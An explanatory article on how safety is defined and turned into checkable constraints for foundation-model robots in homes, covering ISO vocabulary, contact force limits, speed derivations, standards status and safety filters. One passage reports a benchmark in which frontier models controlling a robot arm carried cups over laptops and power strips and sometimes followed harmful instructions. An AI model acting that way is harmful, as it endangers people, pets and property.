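# Defining and Specifying Safety for Robots Run by Foundation Models in Homes and Other Human Settings

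## Safety as a category and safety as a constraint

A foundation model is a large neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that engineers pretrain on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of such models in robots to about 2018. At first the models recognised objects and parsed requests. Later ones plan whole chores or drive the motors directly, and the robots that use them have begun to leave fenced workplaces. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That figure is a completion rate for chores such as folding towels and making beds. Measuring safety in those homes would require a separate count of unsafe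 moments, and researchers would first have to decide what "unsafe" means.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to carry a hot drink across the living room, past a person on the sofa. The household wants the robot to follow the rule "Do not hurt anyone", but no motor controller can check that rule because it contains no distance, speed or temperature. A controller can check "Keep every part of the arm at least 0.3 m from any person" many times a second. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of rule a *safety definition*, a conceptual category of safety that tells people what kind of harm or failure counts. They call the second a *safety specification*, an explicit constraint that the robot must satisfy while it operates. Translating a definition into a specification leaves out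 some of what the household wants. The 0.3 m rule, for example, does not account for the heat of the drink or protect a dog.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers had a vocabulary for defining safety long before foundation models. Much of it is in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case the heat of the drink. The person on the sofa is in a *hazardous situation* while a spill could reach them, and the jolt that tips the cup is a *hazardous event*. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where tolerable risk is the level people accept in a particular context, given society's current values.

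"Do not hurt anyone" is therefore stricter than the engineers' own definition. A household accepts some chance that a guest carrying tea will spill it, and may accept a similar chance from a robot. ISO/IEC also warn that the public tends to misunderstand "safe" as "protected from all hazards", when it means protected only from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The term doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought of.

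Sources disagree about who or what can suffer harm. ISO 12100 is the general standard for machine design. Its draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), limits harm to physical injury or damage to health, and excludes domestic animals, property and the environment. A scalded dog or a drenched laptop would not count as harm under that text. The revision is still in progress; *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists another draft in July 2026, with comments open until mid-September. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider scope that covers people, animals, property and the robot itself. The scope a designer chooses determines which safety specifications get written.

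*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO/IEC include the behaviour of children and of elderly and disabled people in this, so the designer has to account for a toddler who grabs at the passing cup. The ISO 12100 draft excludes misuse from the risk assessment if it is illegal or if nobody could readily predict it. This boundary is workable for a machine with six buttons but much harder to find for a robot that takes free-form sentences. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that the ability to follow such instructions enlarges the space of possible abuse, and that ordinary users may stumble on unsafe behaviour through requests the designers never anticipated.

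When a risk is not tolerable, the designer works through three kinds of measure in a fixed order. The first is inherently safe design. For example, serving the drink lukewarm, or in a cup with a locking lid, removes most of the hazard. Guards and protective devices come second, and the 0.3 m rule belongs with them. Warnings come last, since people may not follow them. The typical robot-safety specification ranks low on this list. A lid would protect the person on the sofa better than a distance rule, but nobody can fit a lid to every object that a general-purpose robot might pick up.

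The probability half of risk is also hard to estimate. Twenty drinks delivered without a spill are weak evidence that the robot rarely spills. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, zero failures in 20 independent trials support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 13.9%. With 50 clean trials, the bound falls to 5.8%. Neither bound covers a different room or a fuller cup. ISO makes the related point that the lack of an accident history is not grounds for presuming that a machine's risk is low.

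*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends a living log in which every intolerable hazard has its own row, so that the link between a hazard and its constraint stays visible. The row records how the harm would come about, the control that prevents it, the detector that monitors for it at run time, the fallback, and the test that provides the evidence. In the paper's example, the hazard is a person entering unexpectedly during a handover, which leads to a requirement to detect humans and a calculation of protective distance. A new camera, a firmware update or a rearranged room can invalidate the evidence and reopen the row.

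### Action, decision and human-centred safety

Kim and colleagues sort safety definitions for these robots into three categories. They write that before foundation models, robotics dealt mainly with *action safety*, which means keeping physical execution within well-defined limits. Its specifications include joint limits, collision avoidance and limits on force (which have their own standards). Control engineers know how to state these and largely how to enforce them.

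*Decision safety* means that the robot's proposed action is appropriate, given the meaning of the objects, the task and the context. In the paper's examples, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or pour coffee too fast. An arm can start a fire by putting the toy on the stove even if it moves gently, stays well within its joint limits and touches nothing on the way.

The third category, *human-centred safety*, concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy as they interact with it over time, so that physical, cognitive and social risks stay acceptable. Miscalibrated trust is one of the paper's examples of failure. Someone who has watched a robot carry forty drinks without trouble may stop moving their hand out of its way.

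The three categories are not equally close to being specifications, and the scheme has a worked-out specification for only one. A joint limit is a number in a data sheet. The rule about the toy is an English sentence, and a machine can check it only after something has tied "soft toy" and "hot" to particular objects and readings in the scene, a step roboticists call *grounding*. "Too fast" needs a flow rate. For human-centred safety, Kim and colleagues list causes of failure (misaligned expectations, people who keep adapting, misplaced trust) but give no constraints. They say perceived safety is hard to encode as fixed constraints because it is subjective and varies from person to person. Other researchers draw the boundaries differently, and Kim and colleagues use theirs to argue for separate guardrails, components outside the main model that can block its proposals. The scheme is still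 useful for asking which kind of safety a constraint was meant to provide.

### What classical robot safety assumed

The ISO 12100 draft sets out the older method step by step. Even its definition of a machine mentions parts joined together "for a specific application". Risk assessment begins with the machine's limits: what people will use it for, who those people are, the space it moves in and how long its parts last. The designer then identifies the hazards in every task and every phase of the machine's life. Risk reduction comes only after that, as a design feature, safeguard or instruction that is in place before the machine goes into service.

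This approach rests on four assumptions: the task is known, the space is known, someone can list the hazards in advance, and the constraints that address those hazards are fixed before use. Factories made all four roughly true by keeping people out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier robotics research relied on closed environments with restricted entry, where pressing the emergency stop button solved the problem if a robot caused an incident. In a living room, stopping the robot may not remove the hazard, because it could still be holding a hot drink.

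Assuming a specified task and space also allows a compact mathematical definition of physical safety, which Sinha and colleagues give as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. Decades of control theory rest on this definition, as do strong assurances for drones and autonomous vehicles. The ISO 12100 draft also has designers consider domestic use, the general public and children, but this approach requires them to be able to list the possible hazards. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, attributes the difficulty of homes less to the chores than to how unstructured and full of people homes are. Those same conditions prevent designers from making a complete list of hazards.

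The draft adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the possible causes of a malfunction. But it defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an intended function, and a robot can deliver a drink to the right place by a dangerous route even if nothing has broken and its AI has not changed. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes pictures of similar cases. In the study, six frontier models controlled a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. One task was to put a cup on a coaster, with a laptop lying in between. In another scene, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Without added safeguards, the models' harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%.

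Those rates don't predict how often a robot would injure someone in a real kitchen, because the benchmark deliberately tests hazardous situations. In 29 of the simulated tasks, the instruction itself is harmful, and the test is whether the robot refuses it. The benchmark also counts potential harm as harm. Carrying a knife over someone's hand counts, for example, though Guide 51 would class it as a hazardous situation. The rates do show that models able to control a robot arm often fail to avoid hazards that a collision check would not detect.

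### Three places for a foundation model

Which of the four assumptions gives way depends on where the model sits in the robot.

The foundation model can be used for *perception*. Kim and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose object detector builds on CLIP, a network that matches images to text, while conventional software plans and executes the movements. The detector can find objects that nobody listed in advance, so the assumption of a known space no longer holds. The task and the limits on motion can stay as fixed as before, but the reliability of the labels those limits depend on changes. The robot may mistake a fragile glass container for a plastic one and grip it with the wrong force. In the living room, it might mistake a full mug for an empty one. The 0.3 m rule would still work, but only around people the detector had found.

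A foundation model can be used for *planning*, where a language model turns an instruction such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of ready-made skills, like moving to a place or grabbing an object. Engineers may have tested each skill thoroughly, but the sequence is new every time, so they can't list hazards task by task. Driving to a table and setting down a pan are each harmless skills, but combining them is hazardous if the pan is hot and the table is wood. Sinha and colleagues call it infeasible to enumerate the long tail of such constraints. Their examples, an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old and a blanket left on a space heater, suggest that these hazards may be hard to anticipate even though they are obvious once someone mentions them.

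The model can also take *direct control* of the robot. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, maps camera images and an instruction straight to robot motion. Google's RT-2 did this by writing movements as tokens, the units a language model uses for text. A VLA removes the assumptions of a known task and a known space, and it weakens the fourth assumption, that the constraint is fixed before use. A limit on joint angle or clearance still works because it applies to the output command, but a rule such as "no hot drinks over the laptop" needs some statement of what the robot is about to do, and this type of VLA produces no explicit plan to check. Kim and colleagues add that each command may look reasonable by itself while the sequence gradually uses up the clearance in a cluttered scene. For this design, their proposal mainly provides action safety, and it provides decision safety only to the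 extent that the model's uncertainty gives a warning.

### One drink, several specifications

In the living room, "do not hurt anyone" becomes quite different constraints depending on how the designer imagines someone getting hurt. The table lists some candidates. The illustrative distances come from Kim and colleagues, and the rule about new tasks follows an example from Tsai and colleagues.

| Specification | Category | How someone still comes to harm |
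|---|---|---|
| Keep the arm 0.3 m from any person | Action safety | The cup tips, and the liquid travels further than the arm |
| Limit the cup's tilt and acceleration | Action safety | A person reaches for the cup and knocks it |
| Keep 1.0 m away while the load is hot | Decision safety | The detector labels the mug empty, so the rule never applies |
| Put the drink down before starting a new task | Decision safety | The nearest surface is a low table beside a toddler |
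| Slow down and signal before passing someone | Human-centred safety | The person takes the signal for an offer of the drink |

Each rule is sensible, but a robot could follow any one of them perfectly and someone could still be scalded. Combining the rules helps, but the last column would then list less obvious failures. Some of its entries also cross categories. The person who misreads the signal, for example, suffers a physical burn because of a misunderstanding. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes more generally that poorly communicated hazards can raise physical risk by encouraging people to come too close or put their hands in the wrong place.

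Tsai and colleagues, who use the same hot drink example, divide the path from objective to outcome into six elements. The first two are the task objective (deliver the drink) and the intended safety requirement (do not spill it on a person or animal). The next two are the representation of that requirement in rules, cost functions or learned behaviour, and the robot's evidence about the load, the route and whoever is nearby. The last two are the action the robot selects or permits and the physical outcome. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The implemented rule may leave out the dog, the camera frame used to approve an action may be out of date by the time the arm moves, or the floor may be more slippery than predicted. Passing a check therefore shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the requirement, given the evidence used at that moment.

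A specification can cause the harm it was written to prevent. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks in and heads for its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, so the robot freezes mid-motion, still holding the pan, while the child keeps walking. Kim and colleagues instead propose a keep-out region that moves with the child and whose radius depends on the risk of a burn, perhaps 1.0 m where a collision alone would call for 0.3 m. The robot then slows down, goes around the region and puts the pan down farther away. This specification is better because it captures more of the definition of safety, namely that the pan is hot and has to be put down somewhere. The 1.0 m radius is still a guess about this pan and this child. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* defines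 safety as keeping physical risk within an envelope specific to the task and the user, and under that definition no single distance could be right for both a toddler and an adult.

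## Force limits and safety standards, from factory arms to home robots

A clearance rule, such as the 0.3 m around the person on the sofa, prevents contact, so it doesn't help a robot that has to hand someone a cup or steady them as they stand up. Those jobs need a specification that permits contact but limits how much it can hurt. Engineers developed one for factory arms. Its underlying definition of safety is roughly "a collision must not cause pain or injury", and it sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body, from which a designer can calculate a maximum speed. Few other safety definitions in robotics come with numbers this detailed. Like joint limits, these force and pressure limits still work when a vision-language-action model runs the arm.

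### Limits on force and pressure

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes four ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. The robot can stop when someone comes near, move only while a person guides it by hand, or adjust its speed to the distance between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the fourth, *power and force limiting*, is the only one designed for a moving robot that may bump into someone.

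Power and force limiting lets a factory remove the fence around a robot. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists force sensors, limits on speed and range of motion, rounded edges, padding and elastic grippers as replacements. The designer then works out where the robot might hit or trap someone and measures those contacts with a spring-loaded gauge. Each contact must stay within both a pressure limit and a force limit. The pressure limit covers edges and corners, which concentrate a small force on a small patch of skin. The force limit protects deeper tissue from padded or broad surfaces that would pass the pressure test. The robot must also not knock the worker over.

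The acceptable force depends on whether the body part can move away. In *clamping*, which the standard calls quasi-static contact, the robot traps a hand against a table and keeps pressing. In a *free impact*, or transient contact, the robot bumps the hand and the hand recoils. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so the impact limits are twice the clamping limits, except for the head, which has no separate allowance for impacts. These are some of the values in the annex of the DGUV guide, and ISO/TS 15066 uses the same ones. For scale, 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg object.

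| Body region | Clamping force | Free-impact force | Clamping pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

Designers are supposed to keep the robot away from people's heads, even under foreseeable misuse. Where they can't fully do so, DGUV tells them to minimize head contacts and measure those that remain. The robot must never contact the eyes or larynx. On a production line, designers can keep the arm away from heads mostly through layout, since the workers are adults and the arm can stay low. In a kitchen, a low arm may be at the height of a small child's head.

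The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 body locations on 100 healthy adults, increasing the force until each volunteer said it had begun to hurt. The published limit for each location is the third quartile of these pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure. Such a limit may be reasonable for a rare accident at work, but it doesn't ensure that contact is painless.

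DGUV's occupational safety institute took the force limits, unlike the pressure limits, from a review of 180 publications. They refer to injuries below level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where level 1 is a minor injury. The pressure limits therefore define safety by the onset of pain and the force limits by the onset of injury, and a robot has to satisfy both. The factor of two for impacts also came from the literature, where the reported multipliers were two or more.

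Most of these limits are preliminary. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022) that only the clamping pressures are based on the Mainz experiment. The limits for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces were estimates from published data, which ISO meant to replace once better values became available. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the German research institute that ran the follow-up studies, also calls most of the limits provisional.

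Behrens and colleagues set out to supply the replacements by testing 112 people at 28 body locations, using a hand-cranked press for clamping and a swinging pendulum for impacts. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. The pendulum swung a little faster each time until the person said "stop". The study produced about 29,000 observations. Men and women had different pain thresholds in several body regions. The gap between impact and clamping thresholds also varied by location, so a single factor of two cannot relate them across the body.

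The results also give some support to the view that the limits are too strict. Other experiments suggest that bruising or swelling begins at around three times the load that first causes pain, and Behrens and colleagues expect pain-based limits to make robots slow. But their volunteers were between 16 and 67, and doctors had excluded anyone whose existing medical conditions might cause complications. The doctors also ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the proposed neck limit is an estimate based on the temple. A threefold margin for healthy adults may not hold for a two-year-old or an 85-year-old on blood thinners.

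ISO nevertheless kept the old contact limits when it revised its main industrial robot standard in 2025, according to Zanella and colleagues. Fraunhofer IFF warns against replacing the limits without also replacing the stiffness values for each body region, because tests that combine new limits with old stiffness values would give wrong results and could put workers at serious risk.

### From a force to a speed

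A robot can measure the force of a collision only once it has happened, so ISO/TS 15066 converts the force limit, such as 280 N against a hand, into a speed limit that the robot can obey before any contact. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the derivation, which needs only basic physics.

Picture the robot as a block of mass m_R sliding at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, which is at rest. Between them is a spring of stiffness k, which stands for the soft tissue. The spring compresses until the two masses move at the same speed, and conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R·v / (m_R + m_H). At that moment the system has lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass* of the pair:

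μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The model assumes that all of the lost energy goes into the spring. A spring pressing with force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the fastest permissible approach:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

If the person is moving too, v is the relative speed. Softer tissue allows a faster approach, and a heavier body part requires a slower one because it recoils less easily.

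Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the specification's values for a hand as a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The force limit for a free impact is 280 N. The specification takes the robot's effective mass to be half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load counts as 11 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and hand is then 1 / (1/11 + 1/0.6), or about 0.57 kg, and the square root of 0.57 × 75,000 is about 207. Dividing 280 by 207 gives a maximum speed of about 1.36 m/s, roughly a walking pace. At that speed, about half a joule of energy goes into the hand.

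Tripling the mass of the arm's moving parts, to 60 kg, only lowers the permitted speed to 1.33 m/s. This is because the reduced mass can never exceed the mass of the lighter object, and a free hand is light. But a hand resting on a table can't recoil, so its effective mass is that of the table and whatever the table stands on, which can be treated as infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's full 11 kg.

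The next table applies the formula to the same arm in four situations. The mass and stiffness for the face come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

| Contact | Force limit | Effective body mass | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to recoil | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand against a table, impact limit | 280 N | Infinite | 0.31 m/s |
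| Hand against a table, clamping limit | 140 N | Infinite | 0.15 m/s |
| Face, clamping limit | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The two rows for a hand against a table describe the same accident, and choosing between them is a problem for designers. Kirschner and colleagues found that ISO/TS 15066 first defines quasi-static contact as contact with a body part that cannot move away, and later adds that the force must last for an extended time. Most modern collaborative arms pull back as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand against the table is trapped only for an instant, and the contact fits neither definition properly. Guidance from the Austrian certification group TÜV AUSTRIA treats a contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards. A designer who follows that reading and also uses the ordinary mass of a hand would let the arm run at 1.36 m/s, more than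 four times the speed the formula allows for an immovable hand.

Kirschner and colleagues list five ways to assess this contact. Two have no formula and require measurements on the actual robot. The formula's inputs can also be hard to find. They could find reliable manufacturer's data on the masses of the moving parts for only one of the four commercial robots in their experiments.

The assumption of half the moving mass is crude, since the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two collaborative arms downwards onto a force gauge at different points in their workspace. The impact forces varied by more than 100% and were higher near the base and at lower heights, whereas the standard formula gives a single speed for the whole workspace. The linear spring model is also a simplification, since real tissue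 stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy. However, Behrens and colleagues say earlier studies found that the model gives a good estimate of peak force.

A fixed speed limit is an alternative to the formula. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, the second part of the industrial standard, under which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. The formula allows only about half that speed for contact with a face, so the fixed limit seems to depend on the designer having kept people's heads out of the robot's path.

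A robot that obeys these limits everywhere will be slow even when the nearest person is across the room, because most versions of power and force limiting assume that contact could happen at any moment. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could meet the standards' demands by staying switched off. Some researchers have the robot switch between contact limits and distance monitoring depending on how close people are. A component that makes this kind of adjustment while the robot moves is one form of runtime safety filter.

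### A weak robot with a knife

The formula counts whatever the robot is carrying only as mass, so a kilogram of boiling soup gives the same speed limit as a kilogram of flour. Roberta Nelson Shea, then the engineer responsible for technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, raised this problem at a safety conference in Cincinnati in 2016. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Nelson Shea asked whether a "wimpy" robot, one that limits its power and force, is an acceptable collaborative application if its job is to manipulate a knife, and answered that it is not and that the knife needs proper guarding. Nelson Shea's slides for *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update* include the example of the same weak robot juggling explosives or knives.

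If 2 cm of a blade with an edge a tenth of a millimetre wide touches the back of a hand, the contact area is 0.02 cm². A pressure limit of 190 N/cm² then allows a force of only 3.8 N, compared with the 140 N in the force column. Even that figure means little for a knife, because the researchers measured pain with a blunt-edged probe over a centimetre wide, which doesn't cut. Under ISO/TS 15066, which covers only blunt contact, designers should avoid sharp contact in every case.

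Finer force control wouldn't make the application safe either. A collaborative robot, or "cobot", is an arm designed to work beside people, and Robotics 24/7's *Are Collaborative Robots Really Safe and Easy to Use?* explains that one sensitive enough never to cut a worker could not do its job of cutting. A useful specification for a robot with a knife therefore mainly covers where the blade may go and who may be nearby, and the arm's force limit is a minor part of it.

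ISO built this lesson into the new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, published in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as a component. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the application and the cell it operates in, and includes the collaborative requirements from ISO/TS 15066. Under the new edition, Zanella and colleagues write, only the application can be designed, verified and validated as collaborative. They warn that people who believe a cobot is safe by construction may leave out other protection.

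The American version of the standard replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative application" (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*). Nelson Shea told The Fabricator that "collaborative robot" began as a marketing term.

Several other changes affect how machines enforce safety rules. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that the 2011 edition required the control system to be equally reliable for all safety functions. The new edition lists almost every function a designer might need and gives each a default *performance level*, a grade for how dependably the control system must carry it out. The function that caps reduced speed at 0.25 m/s has a higher default grade than the emergency stop. Designers can depart from a default if they do a more thorough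 risk assessment. Very weak robots now have their own class with lighter requirements. The new edition also adds a "normal stop" function, which should stop the robot without, for example, accidentally dropping its load. A household robot holding a hot pan would need a similar function.

Manufacturers in Europe have a strong reason to follow the new edition. The European Commission listed it as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who apply it can presume that their machines meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

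Judging the application works well when the application is known in advance. A factory's integrator (the firm that installs the arm) knows which knife the gripper will hold and at which bench, and can put a screen around it. A person at home who tells a robot to slice some bread creates a new application that no integrator will assess. The robot itself would have to recognise that the object is a knife and that different limits now apply, so action safety depends on decision safety.

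### People of any age, in any home

The factory rules rely on assumptions about the people near the robot. DGUV's precautions include qualified operators, sufficient lighting, freedom from distraction and no bystanders in the robot's area. Neither the DGUV guide nor ISO 10218 covers household robots, though ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the principles of ISO 10218 can be applied to other kinds of robots.

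ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) does cover homes. It applies to mobile servant robots, physical assistants that help a person move, and robots that carry people. The intended users can be of any age or capability. Where appropriate, it also covers domestic animals and property, which it calls "safety-related objects", so harm to a pet or a laptop can count here even though it falls outside ISO's general machinery standard. It excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h.

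This definition of safety is much broader than the one behind the force table, but it came with fewer measurable limits. According to ISO's summary, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts when the standard came out. Two years later, ISO/TS 15066 supplied such limits for industrial workers. A maker of home robots could use them, but would be applying results from healthy adults to people whom those experiments left out. The force limits also don't cover what happens after the contact. A push that a factory worker barely notices could make a frail person fall and be injured by hitting the floor.

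ISO has been revising the standard for years, and the new edition extends it from personal care robots to service robots in general, including commercial ones. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and it was still at that stage in June 2026. It appears not to have been published as of December 2026, so a company launching a home robot today still works to the 2014 edition, which predates the use of foundation models in robots.

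A humanoid that loses power can fall on someone, unlike an industrial arm bolted to the floor, so an emergency stop can itself create a hazard. A committee is drafting a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether legged or wheeled: ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft covers only industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, so humanoids will have a dedicated standard for industrial use before they have one for homes.

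| Standard | What it covers | Latest known status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robots, their applications and cells | Published February 2025; harmonised in the EU since September 2026 |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Contact limits for collaborative industrial applications | Content now in ISO 10218-2; engineers still cite it |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including in homes | Current, marked for revision |
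| ISO/FDIS 13482 | Service robots, personal and commercial | Final draft awaiting approval |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft under consultation |
| ISO/WD 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft |

The last row is a working draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was on its second version in April 2026. It would set common requirements for robots, but ISO excludes the industrial robots that ISO 10218 covers and the service robots that ISO 13482 covers. The draft therefore doesn't fully address robots that move between factory and home.

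In 2025, a study group at the engineering association IEEE identified classification, stability and human-robot interaction as the areas where standards for humanoids need work. Classification matters because "humanoid" describes a shape, and a rule about falling must account for the robot's weight, height and means of balance. National governments may act before the international committees do. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that China's industry ministry gave notice on 2 December of a planned mandatory standard on humanoid ethics, alongside eight others that include mechanical and electrical safety.

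The market is still small. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). They were meant for commercial and professional use, and many current applications still need a remote human operator. The federation names safety standards among the obstacles to wider adoption, but research has focused more on other topics. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standardisation or social and ethical questions.

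### Should a standard set limits or prescribe a process?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticizes the revision of ISO 13482 in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum. Lee argues that the revision directs manufacturers to identify hazards, assess risks and consider how people will use the robot, but does not provide binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise between a person and a robot.

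Lee starts from the claim that the robot changes what the person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next. For instance, someone with an unsteady walk might step back from an approaching arm, and the robot might then plan around a position the person is already leaving. This exchange could end in a fall even if each of the robot's movements stayed within its force and speed limits. On this view, safety is a property of the robot and the person together, so testing the robot alone cannot establish it.

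Engineers would usually respond to such a problem by narrowing the conditions of use. Lee thinks that defeats the purpose of a home robot, because homes normally contain children, visitors, pets and clutter, not just healthy adults in tidy rooms. Lee also asks whose way of walking should be the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk goes into the standard. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet they have no systematic place in the working groups that write the standard.

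Defenders of process-based standards can argue, among other things, that a binding limit needs data that do not exist. ISO published the estimates in its force table as preliminary values in 2016, and nine years later they went unchanged into the new edition of ISO 10218. If experts can't yet say how hard a robot may bump a child, they can't set a limit on how much it may startle one. A premature limit could also do harm by leading manufacturers to focus on meeting it instead of thinking about the hazard.

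The defender can add that ISO 13482 has to cover both robots that fetch drinks and robots that lift people out of bed. Each manufacturer knows its own machine better than a committee does, and a duty to assess risks can also cover machines that nobody has invented yet. BSI, the British standards body, lists an ISO technical report that explains how to apply ISO 13482, with examples and extra guidance for designers who have little experience of risk assessment. Enforcement, on this view, is a job for legislators and courts. ISO 10218 gained legal weight in Europe because the European Commission listed it, and the same could happen to a standard for home robots.

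A robot also cannot ensure safety on its own. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person suddenly ran into it while it was standing still. If safety is a property of the relationship between robot and person, the manufacturer becomes responsible for human behaviour that it can influence but not control.

The argument from missing data is the strongest of these, but it only justifies leaving out a pass mark, not the test itself. A standard could require every manufacturer to run the same handover trial with older people and publish who took part and what went wrong, without saying how many stumbles are too many. The results would begin to supply the data that a later edition needs. Common methods matter even where limits already exist. The dispute over the trapped hand shows that two competent engineers can start from the same limit and arrive at very different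 speeds if there is no agreed way to classify the contact.

Lee's question about whose body sets the baseline also applies to the limits engineers already use. The Mainz pressure limits are set at the third quartile of pain thresholds measured in healthy adults. For the replacement limits, Behrens and colleagues had to choose a mix of men and women, and assumed a workforce that is 70% male. These choices are defensible for a factory, and the researchers state them openly. A home robot that uses these limits also relies on those choices, even in households where nobody resembles the people in the experiments.

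## Safety filters and the set of unsafe states

The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 can slow a robot down even when nobody is near. A robot that is supposed to avoid contact can move faster when it has room to stop, so its speed limit should depend on the situation. Control engineers have a general method for writing such limits. They describe the robot and its surroundings with a set of numbers, mark the combinations that count as failure, and put a safety filter between the planner and the motors to keep the system away from those combinations. This method requires an exact definition of failure, which is much easier to write for a collision than for a spilled drink.

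### Failures that the robot can no longer prevent

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, set out a common vocabulary for these methods. The *state* x is a list of variables that is enough to predict how the robot and its environment will behave, such as the distance to a person and the robot's speed. The *dynamics* are the rule that leads from one state to the next:

x_next = f(x, u, d)

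The command is u, and d is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor or an error in the model. The *failure set* contains the states that are outright failures, such as the arm touching someone's face.

The robot must do more than check that its next state lies outside the failure set. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to turn away is still outside that set, but it will crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that seems to violate no constraint now can still make a later catastrophe unavoidable.

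The *unsafe set* therefore has to be larger than the failure set. It contains the failures and every state from which the robot has no guaranteed way to prevent one. The robot can reliably avoid failures only by staying out of the whole unsafe set.

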